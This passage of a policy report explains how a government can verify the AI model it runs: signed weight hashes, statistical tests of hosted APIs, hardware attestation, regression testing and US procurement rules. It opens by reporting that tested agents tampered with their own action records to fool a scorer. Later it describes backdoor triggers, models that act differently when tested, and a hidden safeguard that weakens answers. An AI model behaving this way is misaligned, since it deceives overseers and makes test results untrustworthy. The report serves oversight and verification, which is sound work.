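In the Hugging Face incident, however, the agents knew they were being tested and behaved worse as a result. METR classified 100 agents' reasons for joining the attack, and 97 of those agents showed an interest in the scoring system. At least 20% of all the agents in METR's records showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, they wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not the people at OpenAI. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the records that its graders and monitors see. METR found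 small trial forgeries in about 7% of its records and could not rule out subtler ones. Its figures come from AI classifiers that the investigators had little time to check.

The agents also wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had found the answer, so most of that effort gained them nothing. A test score can therefore make a model look safer than it is, as the Apollo study suggests, or the test can provoke behavior that might be rare in ordinary work. A military buyer who sees only the score can't tell which has happened.

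## How can a government check which model it is running and what it will do?

A government that relies on a model has to check whether the model answering its officers is the one it approved, and whether the approved model does its work acceptably. Neither check is much use alone, because test results apply only to the model tested, and a correctly identified model may still give bad advice.

A government that holds the weights can confirm their identity with routine computing, but an office that uses a vendor-hosted model has to rely on statistics or on a report from the vendor's hardware.

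### Fingerprints for a weights file

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and it works as a fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns "hello" into a 64-character hash beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. It works just as well on a weights file of several hundred gigabytes. Changing one number among billions changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

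The office also needs a trustworthy copy of the correct hash, because an attacker who can replace a file on a download site may also be able to replace the hash listed beside it. The vendor can guard against this by digitally signing the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key made the signature.

The current standard for signing AI models is OpenSSF Model Signing. OpenSSF (2025), a foundation for the security of open-source software, published the specification, which Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and others helped develop. HiddenLayer, a security company that also contributed, reports that NVIDIA's model catalog and Google's Kaggle are adopting it.

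Before delivering a model, a vendor can use software to hash every file and list the file names and hashes in a manifest (Red Hat, *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*), which the vendor then signs. To check the delivered model, a technician runs a single command that specifies the model, the signature and the expected signer (Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives examples). The software checks the signature, then hashes the files again and compares them with the signed list, according to the project's package page, *model-signing 1.1.1*. The check fails if someone has altered any of the files in transit.

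Some signers prove who they are through an online identity service, which is awkward on a sealed network. OpenSSF also supports ordinary public-private key pairs, so a base could receive the vendor's public key by hand and use it to check every later delivery.

A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. But the vendor may have signed a model that already contained a backdoor. A thief with the vendor's secret key could also sign a tampered model, just as the hackers who stole Microsoft's key could sign their own login passes. The check covers only the listed files at the moment someone runs it, so an office should repeat it each time the server loads the weights and also sign its own system prompt and filter settings.

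### Comparing a hosted model's answers

A government office that uses a vendor-hosted model has no access to the weights file, so it can't check the model by hashing that file. It can only study the model's answers, and it needs many of them because a model may answer the same question differently each time.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out a way to do this. The tester sends the same prompts to the hosted service and to a reference copy of the model, and collects several answers to each from both. A program then lines up pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they match. From those counts it calculates a distance:

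distance = (average similarity within the reference answers) + (average similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

If both sets come from the same model, answers match across the sets about as often as within them, and the distance is close to zero, though rarely exactly zero because of chance. The researchers compared the reference model with itself 1,000 times to see how large a distance chance alone produces. They flagged a service if its distance was larger than 95% of those distances, so they would wrongly flag a service that runs the reference model about 5% of the time.

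With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected weights compressed to save memory, or a hidden watermark added to the text, 77.4% of the time in the median case. It detected the mildest compression much less often. It also detected retraining more than half the time, even after only 42 training steps on computer code, although the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

The test almost always detected when the researchers swapped in a different model altogether, except when the two models came from the same family. It distinguished the small and large versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time. This matters because a provider that wanted to save money would probably pick a smaller model from the same family.

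In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tried the test on 31 commercial services from nine companies, all offering Llama models. They used a stricter threshold, with a 1% rate of false alarms, and still flagged 11 of the 31. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Amazon's Bedrock and Perplexity had the most flagged services, while Microsoft's Azure had none. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services also passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that the company had no advance knowledge of the results.)

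These results are more than two years old and do not cover government clouds. A flag doesn't show why a service's answers differ from the reference model's or prove that the service is worse. On a coding test, services that were further from the reference model tended to differ more in accuracy, but the link was only moderate.

### What newer tests can catch

Later researchers have mostly studied providers that cheat. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It combined the 2024 test with a second method that tries to recognize a model from its answers, and found that some of the services were not delivering the models they advertised. According to the paper, a pass should not be treated as proof of which model is running, since the comparison covers only the prompts in the sample.

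*KBF* (2026) identifies models by the limits of their knowledge. It compares a suspect service with the vendor's official one and doesn't need the weights. In trials on 16 commercial services, it caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons where no model had been substituted. But 16 comparisons are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a test that wrongly flagged 15% of honest services would still have about a 7% chance of raising no false alarms in 16 comparisons.

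A provider that sends only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model is much harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) studies this case. Honest providers also run the same model with different settings and default system prompts, which change its answers. When older tests were adjusted to allow for these differences, they could not detect a provider that swapped the model on 10% of 200 requests. *API-TAIL* instead looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the claimed model. An honest change of settings tends to shift the whole batch of answers, while a substitute model produces some that are unusual under any setting.

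A test can miss a small fault for the same reason. In August 2025, Anthropic sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, so a test with 250 answers would have included about two from those servers.

The larger difficulty for a defense office is getting a reference copy of the model to compare against. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test meant to catch providers that actively evade detection, but the tester must be able to run a faithful copy of the model. An office could realistically do this for an open model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss on Bedrock. For Gemini or ChatGPT, the vendor would have to supply the copy or run the comparison itself. The public version of ChatGPT is a poor substitute because ChatGPT Mil probably has different instructions and filters, so the answers would differ even if the weights were identical.

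An office can get around this by using the service's own earlier answers as the reference, as Gao and colleagues suggest. It would save several thousand answers on the day it approves the model and compare new answers with them every week. This check could flag a new system prompt as easily as new weights. That helps an office that wants to know about every change, but someone then has to ask the vendor what changed.

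A vendor could, in principle, supply a mathematical proof that the right model produced each answer, but this is far too slow for large models. One 2022 system cited by Gao and colleagues took 41 minutes to produce a proof for a single prediction by a small image model.

### Asking the hardware

Hardware attestation gives stronger evidence than a comparison of answers, if the vendor agrees to it. The processor itself reports what software it has loaded, in roughly these steps:

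1. The customer sends the server a random number, which will show that the report is fresh.
2. The processor hashes the protected software as it loads.
3. It puts the hashes and the random number into a report and signs it with a key protected inside the chip.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of software it has approved.

The report can also cover the model if the approved software hashes the weights and the system prompt before using them. If someone then rewrote the prompt, as happened with Grok, the report would no longer match.

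The customer no longer has to take the vendor's word, but it has to trust the chip maker to have designed the processor properly and protected its keys. In 2018, researchers showed that a flaw they called Foreshadow let them extract the signing key from Intel processors, and anyone with such a key can forge reports. Someone the customer trusts must also have examined the approved software, because a hash identifies a program without showing what it does. And the officer's request must travel over a connection that ends inside the attested machine. Otherwise a vendor could present a report from one server and answer from another.

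Frequent updates make attestation harder in practice, because the customer has to approve a new hash every time the serving software changes. Attestation could have shown customers that Anthropic had changed its serving software in August 2025, but someone would still have had to test the model's answers to find out that the new version was faulty.

### Testing behavior before and after an update

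A fixed test set is a collection of requests, usually with known good answers, that an office runs before and after every update. A logistics office might use 2,000 old supply reports where it knows which units ran short of fuel.

A government can run the same requests on the old and new versions of a model and compare individual answers as well as total scores. Both versions could score 90% even if the new one gets 100 reports wrong that the old one got right. If all 100 concern the same type of vehicle, the government has found a serious problem that the total score doesn't show.

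The office has to test the whole system its officers use, including the system prompt, filters and connected documents. It should also run each test request several times and keep some of the requests secret, because a vendor that trains on the test requests can raise its score without making the model better at the job.

Rare faults are the hard part. Suppose an update spoils one answer in 10,000. A single random test has a 0.9999 chance of missing the fault, so 1,000 tests have this chance of finding it:

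1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

If a fault affects one in 10,000 answers, an office that runs 1,000 tests has only about a 10% chance of finding it. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 tests, or roughly three divided by the fault's rate. If half a million people each send the model ten requests a day, the same fault spoils about 500 answers daily.

Even 30,000 tests are enough only if whoever marks them recognizes every bad answer. If they recognize only half, the office needs about 60,000. A program can mark fuel totals, but judging a threat assessment takes an expert's time.

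Testers need far fewer tests if they correctly guess where the fault lies. If all the bad answers concern one subject that makes up 1% of requests, and the fault appears once in 100 requests on that subject, about 300 tests there give a 95% chance of finding it. Anthropic's hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 affected one subject, AI development. A few hundred questions on that subject could have exposed the safeguard if the testers could recognize a deliberately weakened answer.

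Even a very large test can miss a backdoor. If the trigger is a specific string of eight lowercase letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and ordinary requests will almost never contain the right one. A clean result on any number of random requests is therefore weak evidence that no backdoor exists. Testers who have the weights can also look for suspicious patterns inside the model. A model that detects when it is being tested raises a similar problem, because it may behave differently in use.

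### What the rules require

Most of these checks need the vendor's help. A vendor has to sign its files, give notice of changes, and let the office test a new version while the old one is still running. US rules address some of this, but those that apply to defense mostly cover the government's own procedures.

| Rule | Status | Scope | What bears on updates, testing or exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget office memorandum M-25-22 | Applies to solicitations issued after October 1, 2025 | Executive agencies, except for national security purchases | Portable data and compatible systems, so that an agency can change vendors |
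| General Services Administration's AI clause | Proposed in June 2026 | Probably the agency's governmentwide contracts | Documentation duties, a cap on decommissioning liability, and a chance for the vendor to fix problems before termination |
| Defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 | Law | The Defense Department and intelligence agencies | A framework for assessing models, security rules for contractors, and optional model contract terms for intelligence agencies |
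| House bill for fiscal year 2027, subcommittee text | Not law | The Defense Department | A 30-day deployment goal, security testing and a registry of versions |

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, is mainly useful for agencies planning how to leave a vendor. It tells them to watch for "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor". But it does not apply to national security purchases, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, so it would not cover a contract for a classified targeting system.

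The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can use, has been drafting an AI clause since January 2026. It published a revised version for comment on June 17, and Holland & Knight (2026) expects the final clause to cover GSA's governmentwide contracts. The clause might then apply to a defense office that bought a chatbot through one of these contracts. It focuses on protecting government data in language models rather than on detecting when a model has changed.

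The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, the latest in force, orders a Pentagon team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, including how to test them, by June 2027. The department then has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that vendors release new frontier models many times a year, so the framework may not keep up. They also note that a system counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year. A model that advises a few dozen targeting analysts could escape the mandatory assessment.

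The same act requires intelligence agencies, some of which belong to the Defense Department, to track how well their AI performs and develop testing standards for widely available models, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. The act also calls for template contract terms that would reduce dependence on vendors' proprietary information, but WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) notes that agencies don't have to use them.

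The House Armed Services Committee's text of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* may bring the department a little closer to checking versions routinely. It would set up a registry that tracks each model's version history, performance and security status on shared platforms such as GenAI.mil. It would also write Hegseth's 30-day deployment goal into law. That section would not require vendors to announce updates, keep old versions running or let the department return to them.

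The House passed its bill in July 2026, but the Senate failed to open debate on its own version, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported. As of mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), so these provisions could change or disappear.

That leaves much of the detail to individual contracts. FedRAMP lets providers announce some model changes after making them, so an office without a stricter contract could run its "before" tests on a model that has already changed.

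### What vendors object to

Vendors have objected most strongly to rules on who may use their technology and for what. GSA's earlier draft would have given the government a license to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", close to the phrase Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over. After industry comments, GSA narrowed the license. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June version also exempts trade secrets from the documentation duties. The exemption is reasonable protection for companies, but it could leave government testers with less information about how a model works.

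A similar dispute has begun over the two 2027 defense bills, which would presume that the government gets broad rights to whatever a contractor delivers unless the contractor proves otherwise with "clear and convincing evidence". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) that the department can already negotiate for and buy any extra rights it needs. The Chamber also argues for mediation that would not force manufacturers to give up the intellectual property on which further investment depends.

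The letter is about defense contractors in general and does not mention model weights. If the presumption did apply to weights, a vendor might refuse to deliver a model and offer only a hosted service. The department would then have fewer ways to check what it was running, even though its formal rights were broader.

A government can check a model without owning it. It needs signed hashes for delivered files, or attestation for a hosted service, along with advance notice of changes and time to test the new version beside the old one. Running both versions takes scarce chips, but a vendor can agree to all of this without giving up its weights. These terms would also be easier to negotiate than a license for every lawful use.
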